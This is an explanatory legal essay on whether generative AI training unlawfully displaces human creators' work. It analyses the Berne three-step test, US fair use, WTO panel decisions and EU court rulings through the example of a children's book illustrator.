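# Testing whether generative AI unlawfully displaces the human work it was trained on

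## What the tests ask and why generative AI is a hard case

Copyright gives authors exclusive control over the copying of their works, but every country allows copying without permission for purposes such as quotation, teaching and research. The main limit on these exceptions is that the copying must not spoil the author's market.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, strains that limit. Developers build it by copying very large numbers of human works, and customers then use its output where they might once have bought from a person. Whether this lost business makes the copying unlawful depends mostly on two legal tests. The three-step test comes from international treaties and also binds the European Union. Fair use is the test in the United States.

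### What copyright covers

The basic treaty is the Berne Convention of 1886, administered by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. It lets authors of books, music, photographs, drawings, illustrations and many other works forbid reproduction of their works "in any manner or form". They do not have to register anything to have this right.

Copyright protects expression, meaning the author's particular creative choices. The *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 2017), which binds members of the World Trade Organization, states that protection extends "to expressions and not to ideas, procedures, methods of operation".

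An illustrator who paints animals in ink and watercolour for children's books might paint a fox reading by lamplight. She can stop people from copying that picture, with its particular pose, lines and arrangement of light, but not from painting another fox reading by a lamp, because that is an idea. She also does not own the style of loose ink outlines with pale washes, or the genre of animal picture books.

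A copy can infringe without being exact. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), notes that the right reaches altered versions that remain "substantially similar" to the original. It also accepts that imitating a style may sometimes reproduce enough of a particular work to count as copying. In most cases, though, a human can lawfully paint a new fox in her style, and that freedom makes the AI case difficult.

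### Training copies works, and deployment puts the model to use

An image model learns from pictures paired with captions. In diffusion, a common method, the training software adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and a caption and remove noise until a new picture appears. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an early and widely used image generator, told the U.S. Copyright Office that they had trained it on two billion image and caption pairs.

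All this requires copies. Someone downloads the pictures, moves them between storage systems, converts their formats and filters the collection. The developer then copies the dataset to faster storage and feeds it to the model in batches, which makes further, temporary copies. These may be too brief to matter in American law. In 2008 an appeals court held that a buffer that kept each fragment of a television programme for no more than 1.2 seconds did not make a copy in the legal sense. But the earlier copies last longer, and deleting them after training does not undo the act of making them. Under an agreed statement in the WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996), storing a protected work in digital form is a reproduction.

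It is harder to say whether the finished model is itself a copy. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, told the U.S. Copyright Office that Stable Diffusion's weights take up about 4 gigabytes and its training pictures about 80,000 gigabytes. That leaves roughly two bytes per picture, far too little to store them all. But some pictures can still be recovered, as when an image model given the name "Ann Graham Lotz" returned a near-duplicate of a portrait in its training data. The Office therefore says the answer depends on the particular work, and that copying the weights can infringe the illustrator's right only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from her pictures.

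A more radical argument is that training copies fall outside the treaty right altogether. *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* (2026), a journal article, defends this position, arguing that the international right of reproduction does not cover copies made for text and data mining (automated analysis of works). The agreed statement on digital storage is an obvious difficulty for this view. The article also concedes that the three-step test still applies where national or regional law adopts it, as EU law does. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), his advice to the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*, Maciej Szpunar treats training as involving reproduction. In practice, the argument usually moves on to whether an exception permits the copying.

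The training stage covers everything up to the finished model. The deployment stage begins when someone, possibly a different company, offers the model or its output to users. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Meta has released weights for anyone to download and run, so an app that sells fox pictures may come from a firm that never handled the training data.

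A provider can also change what users get without retraining the model. For example, ChatGPT's hidden instructions for making images appear to have once barred pictures in the style of artists whose latest work came after 1912. Deployment can itself involve new copying, as when a chatbot fetches a news article from the web to answer a question.

Courts have to assess these acts separately. In *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports that the referring court sent four questions, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers. The results can also differ. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Advocate General Szpunar considers training usually lawful if the developer had lawful access to the works, but sees limits on fetching and retelling press articles.

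### The three-step test

Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention leaves countries free to allow some reproduction without the author's consent, on three conditions:

1. The permission covers only "certain special cases".
2. The copying "does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work".
3. It also "does not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author".

Normal exploitation means the ways right holders earn money from a work, or can be expected to. For the illustrator, that includes book royalties and fees for reprinting the fox on a greeting card. Unreasonable prejudice is disproportionate harm to her legitimate interests, though compensation may make an otherwise excessive harm tolerable.

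Three later instruments repeat the same conditions with small changes. Article 13 of TRIPS applies them to exceptions to any exclusive right, while Berne's Article 9(2) concerns only reproduction. Article 13 also protects the "right holder" instead of the author, so it covers a publisher who has bought the illustrator's rights. Article 10 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty applies the conditions to the rights that treaty grants, including the right to put works online. Article 5(5) of EU Directive 2001/29 makes them part of European Union law.

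The conditions are cumulative, so an exception that fails one fails the test. The treaty versions are addressed to governments and limit the exceptions a legislature may write. They bear only indirectly on whether a particular developer has infringed the copyright in a particular picture. The wording leaves a great deal open, and only one formal decision, by a WTO panel in 2000, has interpreted Article 13.

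### The four factors of fair use

American law takes a different route. Instead of a list of narrow exceptions, Congress in 1976 wrote into statute a general defence that courts had developed over many years. A court deciding whether a use is fair must consider at least the four factors in the United States Code, *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)* (2022):

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education.
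2. The nature of the copyrighted work, for example whether it is fanciful or factual.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that portion is to the whole.
4. The effect of the use on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work".

The congressional committee behind the fair use provision of the United States Code wrote that no generally applicable definition of fair use is possible and that courts must decide each case on its own facts. A developer can therefore lose on any one factor and still win the case.

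Courts consider displacement under the fourth factor. The Supreme Court has twice described this factor as the most important of the four, though its weight varies with the amount of harm and the strength of the other factors. Courts also consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became, in the Supreme Court's phrase, "unrestricted and widespread". Illustrators' incomes might fall noticeably if every developer used every illustrator's pictures, even though one developer's use of one fox picture would hardly affect anyone's income.

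### Three ways the illustrator might lose money

If a small publisher asks an image generator for a fox reading by lamplight, gets a near copy of an illustrator's fox and prints it, the illustrator loses a reprint fee. This is direct substitution, in which a copy of protected expression takes the place of the original. Few people doubt that such a loss counts, but they disagree about how often it happens. Meta told a court in 2025 that its Llama language model could not reproduce more than 1% of any work, while music publishers suing Anthropic alleged that its models had returned identical or nearly identical copies of their works.

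Now suppose the generator never produces anything like her fox. The developer still copied her books to train it without paying for a licence. Her claimed loss is the unpaid fee, and that loss is complete when training ends, even if no one ever uses the model.

This claim is circular. Any copyright owner can say that a user who did not pay should have paid, and if that were enough, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. American courts have responded by counting only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. A market for training licences might qualify, but it can hardly grow if the law lets developers train for free. Part of the evidence therefore depends on the legal answer it is supposed to support.

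The remaining loss is probably the one that worries working illustrators most. Publishers who used to commission an illustrator now generate their own pictures, or buy from a stock library that has filled up with generated ones, so she gets four commissions a year instead of ten. None of the new pictures resembles hers closely enough to infringe. This is called market dilution, and its legal status is unsettled. The U.S. Copyright Office would count it under the fourth factor, while acknowledging that this is "uncharted territory". Kang (2026), writing for the Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, calls it a novel theory contrary to precedent.

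The timing of the lost commissions also makes the tests hard to apply. The developer copied her books to train the model, and the commissions disappeared after it was deployed, perhaps years later and through another company's product. Both tests concern the effects of a use or an exception. If the relevant use is the training copy alone, it has no immediate effect on her commissions, because nobody buys a training copy to put in a picture book. The effect could be large if the use includes the model's later output. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*, a post on the three-step test, acknowledges that people still dispute whether later output should count against an exception for training.

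### What counts as a substitute

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "substitute". Economists call two goods substitutes when a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other. They usually measure this with the cross-price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity sold of one good divided by the percentage change in the price of the other. If generated pictures become 50% cheaper and an illustrator's orders fall by 10% as a result, the elasticity is 0.2. Any elasticity above zero makes the two goods substitutes. They do not have to look alike, so stock photographs can be substitutes for the illustrator's paintings.

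The law defines a substitute more narrowly, because the loss has to come from something that copyright protects. In the American litigation over Google Books, for example, Google had scanned whole books and showed searchers short snippets. A reader who needed only one fact might find it in a snippet and not buy the book. The appeals court accepted that authors could lose some sales this way, but it did not count those losses as relevant harm, because copyright does not protect facts.

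That reasoning is a problem for the illustrator. Google had copied the books, and the snippets this made possible could cost sales, but those lost sales did not count. If the law treats style like fact, commissions she loses to new foxes in her style do not count either. Her best reply is that the statute refers to the "effect" of the use without limiting it to the effect of copies, and that search snippets could not fill a market with competing books. The U.S. Copyright Office makes roughly this argument, stressing the speed and scale at which AI systems generate content.

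The two senses of "substitute" are easy to confuse. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam of an online image marketplace that began accepting AI-generated pictures in December 2022. Total sales rose by 39% while purchases of human-made images fell. Goldberg concluded that the generated images looked like substitutes for human-made ones, which is a fair reading in the economist's sense of the word.

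But Goldberg also said that the AI images were not just copies of existing ones, which a lawyer would need to know before calling the loss direct substitution. Goldberg went on to suggest that AI outputs are substitutes for the human-made "inputs", which is a further claim. A fall in sales of human images on a marketplace does not show that a model trained on those images, or that the fall would have been smaller if the model had trained on others.

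### The order of work

Anyone who has to decide whether AI has unlawfully displaced human work therefore has several separate jobs, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Read the legal test that applies, and see how panels and courts have used it.
2. Decide which harm counts, and in particular whether competition from pictures that copy nothing can count at all.
3. Define the market, choose an outcome such as orders, prices or income, and find a comparison group: similar work that AI has barely touched, as a guide to what would have happened without it.
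4. Measure displacement, the fall in that outcome that AI has caused, whatever its legal status.
5. Estimate the training contribution, the part of the displacement that would not have happened had the developer built the model without the disputed works.
6. Choose whether to limit training, deployment or neither, and whether developers should pay a levy to creators.

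## Reading the three conditions as the WTO panel read them

The only formal ruling on Article 13 of TRIPS is about bars, restaurants and shops that played the radio. In 1999 the European Communities, as the European Union was then known at the World Trade Organization (WTO), complained that American law let these businesses play broadcast music to customers without paying for it. A three-member WTO panel published its report, the WTO's *United States* (2000), in June 2000. Anyone who applies Article 13's three-step test to AI training has to start from the report's definitions.

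Songwriters hold several rights in a song. A radio station pays them to broadcast it, and the Berne Convention gives them a further right when a café plays that broadcast to its customers through a loudspeaker. American collecting societies, chiefly ASCAP and BMI, license this further use and pass the fees on to songwriters and publishers.

Congress had created two exemptions from these fees. The homestyle exemption of 1976 covered people who simply turned on one radio or television of a kind common in private homes. In applying it, courts compared businesses with a 1,055-square-foot fast-food restaurant whose owner, Mr Aiken, had won a Supreme Court case over a radio with four ceiling speakers.

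The business exemption, added in 1998, was much broader. It let shops under 2,000 square feet, and restaurants and bars under 3,750, play radio and television music on any equipment. Larger premises also qualified if they kept to limits such as a maximum of six loudspeakers. Both sides agreed that the homestyle exemption now applied only to "dramatic" music, such as a broadcast of a whole opera, because the business exemption covered ordinary songs. Neither exemption covered CDs or live music.

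The panel found that the homestyle exemption met all three conditions and the business exemption met none. It put the burden of proof on the United States, as the country relying on the exceptions, and on some points this decided the outcome.

### "Certain special cases"

The panel took "certain" to mean that a law must define its exception clearly, though it need not list every situation, and "special" to mean that the exception must also be narrow. The panel refused to ask whether an exemption served a legitimate public purpose. It would consider Congress's stated purpose only as a clue to the exemption's scope.

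Nobody disputed that limits in square feet were clear. The argument was over how many businesses fell under them.

| Type of business | Small enough for the business exemption (1999 estimate) | Small enough for the homestyle exemption (1995 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 70% | 16% |
| Bars | 73% | 13.5% |
| Shops | 45% | 18% |

Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, prepared the 1999 figures for ASCAP, which had a stake in the outcome. The panel could not fully check the method. But the US Congressional Research Service had reached similar figures for restaurants and bars in 1995 (65.2% and 71.8%), using slightly lower size limits.

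The United States wanted to leave out of the count businesses that played no music, played only CDs, or would turn the radio off if they had to pay. The panel refused and counted all potential users, because the exemption let any of these businesses start playing the radio for free at any time. The panel also noted that the negotiators who wrote the relevant Berne right in 1948 specifically had restaurants and tea rooms in mind. A law that exempted most of the users the right was written for could not be a special case.

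The homestyle exemption covered fewer than one in five businesses, and American courts had applied it fairly consistently. It was narrower still because it was limited to operas and similar works.

Whether an exception for AI training is narrow depends on what one counts, and the right measure is not obvious. The panel said that a "case" could be described by its beneficiaries, the equipment, the types of work or other factors. A training exception might have only a few dozen serious users, so it is narrow by that count, but together they copy almost every picture on the public web, which makes it extremely wide if one counts works. The panel mostly counted users, but it gave some weight to the kind of work when it approved the homestyle exemption, so an illustrator could fairly ask a court to count works too.

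### "Normal exploitation"

The panel defined "exploitation" as what copyright owners do to extract economic value from their exclusive rights. "Normal" exploitation must mean less than full use of every right, because otherwise every exception would conflict with it and Article 13 would permit nothing.

"Normal" is difficult to interpret because it can describe either what people usually do or what conforms to a standard. The panel decided to give effect to both meanings.

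The United States had proposed testing the descriptive meaning by asking in which parts of the market an owner would ordinarily expect to earn money, and whether the exemption closes any of them. The panel accepted this as half of the answer. It took the other half from a study group that had prepared the 1967 revision of the Berne Convention. That group wanted to reserve to authors all forms of exploitation that had "considerable economic or practical importance" or were likely to acquire it. The panel therefore counted forms of exploitation that already earn significant revenue and forms that could plausibly become important, considering only current conditions and the near future.

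The resulting test has three parts. The use must be one that the owner's right would cover if not for the exception. It must "enter into economic competition" with the ways owners normally earn money from that right. And the competition must deprive them of "significant or tangible commercial gains".

This test is more demanding than the one the EU had asked for, which would have treated any use that benefited the user economically as part of normal exploitation. The panel thought hardly any exception could survive such a rule.

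The American government also argued that the panel should apply the test to a song's total income. Songwriters earned most of their money from broadcasting, which the exemptions didn't affect, and little from loudspeakers in cafés. The panel rejected this argument and examined each exclusive right separately. Different people may own different rights in the same song, so the owner of a minor right may get none of the income from a major one.

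So a developer who relies on an exception for training copies cannot defend it by showing that illustrators still earn well from exhibiting their work, for example. But the panel only separated rights from one another, and never said whether to separate the different markets within a single right. Reprinting a drawing of a fox on a greeting card and copying it into a training dataset both fall under the right of reproduction, so it is an open question whether healthy reprint fees could make up for lost training fees.

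#### The risk of circular reasoning

The circularity that weakens claims for lost training fees also arose in this case. The United States estimated that collecting societies had licensed between 10.5% and 19% of restaurants before 1998, although about 74% played music. It argued that songwriters could not have expected money from businesses that had never paid.

The panel treated current licensing as relevant but not conclusive evidence of whether a use was part of normal exploitation. It reasoned that if a lack of past payment proved that a use was outside normal exploitation, a country could justify any exception by pointing to the effects of its own law. Owners do not sell licences for uses that the law already makes free, and they may not try to when enforcement costs too much.

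The panel was also unimpressed by a private deal. In 1995 the collecting societies had agreed with a trade association, the NLBA, that its smaller members could play broadcast music under an "exemption licence" costing $30 a year. The United States pointed out that the terms closely resembled the later statute. But the societies could renegotiate or end a contract, while a statute stops the market from developing. The EU added that the societies had probably accepted poor terms because they feared a worse law. AI developers and publishers face similar pressure when they sign licences while courts are still deciding whether training is lawful, so the prices in those deals may reflect legal risk more than value.

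But if evidence of past practice were ignored, an owner could call any unpaid use a lost market. The panel guarded against this by asking for a plausible market in the near future. It still counted the absence of licensing in favour of the homestyle exemption, because nobody had shown it a licence for playing broadcast operas in cafés in any country, or any attempt to sell one in the United States before the exemption existed.

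That also suggests a way to avoid circular reasoning about training licences. Evidence that cannot have been affected by the disputed exception, such as sales in a country without it, carries more weight than evidence from the market where the exception applies.

The panel had little doubt that the business exemption conflicted with the normal exploitation of ordinary songs. Most restaurants and bars, and nearly half of shops, were a major potential source of royalties. Letting cafés play the radio for free also gave them a reason to stop paying to play CDs, and gave the societies a reason to cut the price of CD licences.

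### "Unreasonable prejudice"

The panel accepted that every exception does some harm, so it had to decide how much was too much. It concluded that prejudice becomes unreasonable when an exception causes, or could cause, "an unreasonable loss of income to the copyright owner". This test gives little guidance on how much loss is unreasonable, but it establishes that potential losses count and that money is one measure of an owner's legitimate interests, though not necessarily the only one.

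The United States estimated the yearly loss to European right holders at between $294,113 and $586,332 from ASCAP, plus $122,000 from BMI. The EU estimated the yearly loss to all right holders at $53.65 million.

Part of the gap comes from whose losses each side counted. The United States estimated that Europeans received between 5% and 13.7% of ASCAP's domestic distributions. As a rough check, applying those shares to the whole EU figure gives a European loss of between $2.7 million and $7.4 million, which is still several times the American estimate.

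The rest of the difference comes from method. The United States started from the royalties that the societies had actually distributed, then subtracted everything that did not come from exempt businesses playing the radio. This left out businesses that should have paid but never had. The EU started from the number of businesses under the size limits, assumed that 30.5% of the restaurants and bars played the radio, and multiplied by the lowest licence fees. It also assumed that they would all pay, although no collecting society has ever collected from every business that owed it fees.

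The panel found both figures relevant and did not choose between them. It said that lost potential income had to count as well as lost actual income. The United States lost because it had not shown that the harm was reasonable. But for the homestyle exemption, the panel saw no sign that cafés playing whole operas could cost anyone much money.

The panel remarked that a snapshot of who uses which source of music misses later switching. When one source becomes free, users move towards it over time, and the price of the other sources may fall even for users who stay with them. The same could happen with stock pictures once AI-generated ones cost almost nothing, so a count of lost sales in the first months would understate the loss.

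ASCAP had told its members that it would make up the shortfall by pursuing larger businesses harder. The panel also held this mitigation irrelevant, because WTO law does not require the injured party to repair the damage. By the same reasoning, an illustrator's lost fees still count as a loss even if she makes up for them by teaching evening classes.

The parties later went to arbitration over the benefits that the EU was losing. Those losses could be measured by the fees that owners would have collected in practice, or by the fees that they should have been able to collect under the treaty. Grossman and Mavroidis (2010) put this choice in the subtitle of *US*, their commentary on the arbitration, as "Would've or Should've?" The dispute over the $53.65 million was largely about the same choice.

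A government can lose under Article 13 and leave its copyright statute unchanged for a very long time. After the ruling, the United States announced in August 2000 that it would comply, according to an arbitrator's award on the timetable, the WTO's *United States* (2017). It was still filing progress reports in July 2021, including the WTO's *United States* (2021).

### Copying to prepare a competing product

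AI developers copy works to build something that may later compete with those works. The closest WTO case, *Canada* (2000), concerned medicines and two exceptions in Canadian patent law. A different panel published it a few months before the music ruling.

Article 30 of TRIPS sets three conditions for patent exceptions, in wording somewhat more favorable to users than the copyright version. The exception must be "limited". It must not "unreasonably" conflict with normal exploitation of the patent, whereas a copyright exception fails if it conflicts at all. And it must not unreasonably prejudice the patent owner's legitimate interests, taking account of the legitimate interests of third parties.

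Makers of generic drugs need about three to six and a half years to develop their version and get it approved. Canada let them make and use a patented drug during the patent's life for the tests that regulators required, so that they could enter the market as soon as the patent ended. It also let them manufacture and store the drug during the patent's last six months, for sale afterwards. UNCTAD's *Canada-Patent Protection of Pharmaceutical Products*, a short case summary, reports that the exception for regulatory tests was consistent with TRIPS and the one for stockpiling was not.

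The panel thought the testing exception was limited because it allowed only what regulators required and no commercial use of the drugs produced. It recognised that the exception could lose the patent owner a great deal of money by letting competitors enter the market years earlier. But it did not consider the extra years without competition part of the patent's normal exploitation, because they were an unintended effect of combining patent law with drug regulation. Most patent owners never had those extra years, since their products need no such approval.

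The stockpiling exception failed because it set no limit on quantity. For six months, it removed the patent owner's right to stop others from making the product. Canada replied that nobody could sell the stockpile to consumers until the patent expired. The WTO panel answered that manufacturing for sale is a competitive commercial act even when the revenue comes later.

The first half of this ruling gives developers some support. A generic drug sold after the patent expires infringes nothing, and neither does a new fox that copies no protected expression. In both cases, someone copies protected material to reach a market that the owner has no right to close. If preparing to compete lawfully always conflicted with normal exploitation, the testing exception should have failed.

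But the second half helps an illustrator just as much. Developers often say that the training copy itself harms nobody, because the lost sale comes months or years later. The stockpiling ruling is a good answer to that argument. The illustrator can add that her copyright has not expired, so the competition arrives during the term of protection rather than after it.

Neither half of the ruling fits generative AI very well. The test batches in Canada had no commercial use, while a trained model usually does. The stockpiled pills were the patented invention itself, while most generated pictures are not copies of anyone's picture. For AI, I think the ruling establishes at most that copying for the sake of later competition is not automatically forbidden, and that the passage of time does not automatically excuse it.

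### Whether payment can cure a conflict

The wording of the copyright conditions dates from a 1967 diplomatic conference in Stockholm. The Berne Convention had contained no general right of reproduction until then, and the main difficulty in adding one was finding a formula for exceptions. The committee in charge used photocopying to explain its formula, in a passage that the WTO panel quotes.

Photocopying that produces a very large number of copies may conflict with normal exploitation, in which case the law may not permit it at all. If companies make a rather large number for their own use, the harm may still be reasonable, provided that national law makes them pay "equitable remuneration". A small number of copies may be allowed without payment, particularly for individual or scientific use.

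On this reading, payment can save an exception by reducing an author's loss to a reasonable level, but only if the exception does not conflict with normal exploitation. The committee deliberately put the question of normal exploitation before the question of prejudice for this reason.

If AI training conflicts with the normal exploitation of works, a levy cannot make the exception valid, and developers need permission. If training causes only heavy prejudice, a levy might be enough. The condition under which a court considers lost income could therefore determine whether rightsholders can refuse training or only be paid for it.

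The photocopying example does not show which of these applies to training. A developer copies billions of pictures, which sounds like the forbidden case, but it makes only a few copies of each. Nobody looks at those copies in place of the original, whereas an engineer might read a photocopied article instead of buying the journal.

The music panel did not have to decide whether an exception must meet all three conditions, because both governments agreed that it must. The American exemptions paid songwriters nothing, so the panel also did not have to decide whether payment could save an exception that failed a condition. It did mention a separate Berne provision, Article 11*bis*(2), which lets countries replace certain broadcasting rights with a compulsory licence, even where an exception would fail the three conditions, as long as authors receive equitable remuneration. That provision does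 not extend to the general right of reproduction, so countries cannot use it to permit training copies.

Many scholars dislike requiring an exception to pass every condition. Goold calls the dispute between the "Traditional" and "Balanced" interpretations vicious. Geiger, Hilty, Griffiths and colleagues (2008) give the best-known statement of the balanced side in the Max Planck declaration, *A Balanced Interpretation of the “Three-Step Test” in Copyright Law*. They call the test "an indivisible entirety" and want courts to consider the three conditions together, with none taking priority. An exception that did badly on one condition could then survive because it did well overall.

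They mainly argue that the test already stops exceptions from going too far, while nothing stops courts from reading exceptions too narrowly. They also point out that the TRIPS tests for patents, designs and trade marks all mention the interests of third parties, and they treat the absence of this from the copyright test as an omission for judges to repair. On normal exploitation, they say there is no conflict where an exception rests on important competing considerations or counters unreasonable restraints on competition, particularly if authors receive adequate compensation, which may be below the market rate. Under this approach, a levy could help a training exception satisfy the normal exploitation condition, which the Stockholm committee thought payment could not affect.

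The text is against them. Article 13 joins its conditions with "and", and both WTO panels held that an exception must meet every condition. The missing reference to third parties can also be read as deliberate, since the negotiators included one elsewhere in the same treaty. The Max Planck Institute's *International Instrument*, a draft treaty, would expressly require the "comprehensive overall assessment". That may be only a clarification, but the addition makes more sense if the present text does not already require the assessment.

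Still, the two camps differ less in practice than they seem to. A court that requires normal exploitation to be satisfied on its own has to decide what "normal" means, and because the word partly sets a standard, the court can consider policy. The patent panel did this when it asked whether the extra years of exclusivity were essential to the goals of patent law. A judge who thinks that copyright was never meant to protect illustrators from new pictures can say so while applying the normal exploitation condition, without any overall balancing.

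### New works that copy nothing

The cafés were playing the songwriters' own songs. The music panel considered only competition between different uses of protected songs, such as free radio against paid CDs. Nobody suggested that cafés had switched to new songs generated by a machine trained on the old ones, so the panel never had to decide whether harm from works that copy nothing can count.

Both sides can find support in the panel's reasoning. The 1967 study group wanted to allow exceptions only for purposes that did not "enter into economic competition with these works". Building a picture generator is arguably a purpose that competes with pictures, whatever the generated pictures look like. The panel's willingness to consider future switching and falling prices supports the same conclusion.

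But the panel's own test is narrower than the study group's phrase, because it counts competition only from uses that the owner's right covers. Those uses include the training copy but not the new fox. The illustrator must therefore persuade a court to treat the copying and the later output as one use, or at least to count the output's sales as an effect of the copying.

Even then, the test protects only the ways in which owners earn money from the right in the copied work. An illustrator loses income from an existing picture of a fox when a publisher generates one instead of reprinting hers. But if the publisher would otherwise have commissioned a new picture, she loses payment for work that does not exist yet, and it is hard to see how that payment could be normal exploitation of the pictures the developer copied.

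## Applying the three-step test in national and EU courts

The WTO panel reviewed a statute in a dispute between governments. An illustrator who objects to AI training would instead sue a company in a national court, and the company would probably rely on a statutory exception. Evidence about her market matters only if she first shows that the judge may apply the three-step test to that exception and that the test covers copies made for training.

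### Whether a judge may apply the test

The treaties tell countries which exceptions they may write, so they give little help to a rightsholder who wants a court to apply the three-step test to a particular use. Octavio Espinosa argued that a legislature checks an exception against the test when it passes the law, so nobody should reopen the question each time a user relies on the exception. He made this argument in a reader's comment on *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, an October 2025 blog post by the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, published by Wolters Kluwer. EU law gives users a closed list of exceptions, and that list is of little use if a court can remove an exception after the copying has happened.

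EU law, by contrast, has judges apply the three-step test. Under Article 5(5) of the 2001 directive, exceptions "shall only be applied" where the three conditions hold, and applying exceptions is a judge's job. Spain and France have put similar wording into their own copyright statutes. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice said that Article 5(5) takes effect when member states apply an exception and does not extend any exception's scope.

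A court can use the three-step test to refuse an exception on the facts of one case, or to settle for everyone what the exception covers. The Court of Justice has mostly done the second, which at least gives people a rule they can follow next time.

### Whether the test reaches training copies

Senftleben also argues in *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* that training copies fall outside the treaties altogether. On this view, the right of reproduction exists to control people's enjoyment of a work, but mining software extracts patterns without anyone reading or viewing the copy. If that is correct, the treaties put no limit on mining exceptions.

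*TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI*, a reply on the copyright law blog IPKat, rejects any such reading. It argues that every copy made while developing a model engages the reproduction right, however briefly the copy exists, and that the idea of copying only the "non-expressive" parts of a work is wrong both technically and legally.

Inside the EU the dispute hardly matters. Article 2 of the 2001 directive covers reproduction that is "temporary or permanent", and Article 7(2) of the 2019 copyright directive expressly applies the three-step test to that directive's two exceptions for text and data mining:

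- Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. Owners cannot opt out.
- Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the owner has reserved the right. For works online, the reservation has to be in an appropriate form, such as one that machines can read.

Both exceptions require lawful access to the works. The European Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the research exception. The broader one appeared during the negotiations, first as optional for countries and then as mandatory (Rosati 2025, *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*).

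All this happened before generative AI became a commercial product, so the legislature may never have checked Article 4 against the test with picture generators in mind. It had another chance to do so with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act mentions the mining exceptions in connection with generative models and requires developers to respect opt-outs, which Wolters Kluwer reads as a clear sign that the legislature expected the exceptions to cover training.

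In *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Jensen (2026) doubts that the text and data mining exceptions pass the three-step test when developers use them for generative AI. The report includes a draft resolution asking member states to declare the exceptions inapplicable to AI training. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, and such a resolution would not bind a court. For now, judges in the EU have to assume that the exceptions can apply to training and then decide how far the three conditions limit them.

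### Courts that presumed harm

Stéphane Perquin bought the film *Mulholland Drive* on DVD and wanted to copy it onto a video cassette to watch at his mother's house, but the disc's copy protection stopped him. He and a consumer association sued, relying on the French exception for private copying. In 2005 the Paris appeals court agreed with them, reasoning that a copy for private use, with no sign of abuse, did not harm the normal exploitation of the film on DVD.

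France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that ruling in February 2006. It told judges to consider the risks of the new digital environment and the importance of DVD sales for recovering the costs of making films. It did not ask whether Perquin would have bought a second copy, or require the producers to prove that private copying had reduced this film's sales. Its reasoning only makes sense if one imagines many buyers doing what Perquin wanted to do. American courts similarly consider what would happen if a use became widespread.

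The Court of Justice also decided *ACI Adam* without sales figures. The Netherlands allowed private copying even from pirated sources, and it took those copies into account when setting the levy that makers and importers of blank discs had to pay. Some of these firms objected to paying for pirated copies. The court agreed that the private copying exception did not cover unlawful sources. It reasoned that allowing such copies would encourage the circulation of pirated works, which would inevitably reduce sales and other lawful transactions and so harm normal exploitation.

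In *Filmspeler* (2017), Jack Wullems sold a media player with preinstalled software that linked to pirated films, and he advertised it as a way to avoid paying for them. Streaming a film makes temporary copies of it, and EU law has an exception for some temporary copies, but the Court of Justice refused to apply it here. The Court held that streaming from unlawful sources would usually reduce lawful transactions, and it again found that the copying conflicted with the normal exploitation of the works and unreasonably prejudiced the rightholders.

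The IPKat draws from *ACI Adam* and the WTO music case the broad rule that an exception fails once it could reduce lawful sales to the point where the free use competes with the paid one. That goes somewhat further than the Dutch case requires. In all three cases, people were copying the film or song itself, and somebody was going to watch or listen to the copy. It is reasonable to presume that a free copy of a film replaces some purchases of that film, but much less obvious that a training copy of a fox picture replaces the sale of anything except a training licence.

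The presumption works well against a developer who takes its training material from pirate sites, because that developer could at least have bought the books. According to Cornelißen, Advocate General Szpunar would also deny the mining exception to developers who use obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection.

Copies of material that a website has put online with permission can pass the test. In *PRCA v NLA* (2014), the Court of Justice considered the copies that a browser makes on screen and in its cache when somebody reads a news page. It found that these copies passed because the publishers had agreed to put the articles online and reading them there was normal exploitation. A developer could try to apply this reasoning to pictures on the open web, but it would fit poorly. An illustrator who posts a picture of a fox on her website expects people to look at it, but that does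 not mean she expects a company to build a picture generator with it.

### Courts that used the test to defend copying

The library of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, scanned journal articles on request and emailed them to customers. Three scientific publishers sued. They sold single articles from their own online archives, so the library was offering something close to their product. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court nevertheless sided with the library in November 2014.

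Swiss law does not let a library copy a complete work that is still on sale. The court treated the whole journal as the work, so a single article was only an extract. In assessing normal exploitation, it considered that publishers earned their money mainly from selling whole journals and collections. The library's service did not threaten those sales enough to create a conflict. Swiss law also required payment for such copies through a collecting society, which helped satisfy the third condition.

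The WTO panel had left open whether income from one market could make up for losses in another market under the same right. The Swiss court in effect said that it could. By that reasoning, a developer could argue that illustrators live on royalties and commissions, and that fees for AI training are too small a part of their income to count as normal exploitation. The illustrator's best reply is that the panel also counted forms of exploitation that could plausibly become important soon, and that new markets are usually smaller than established ones.

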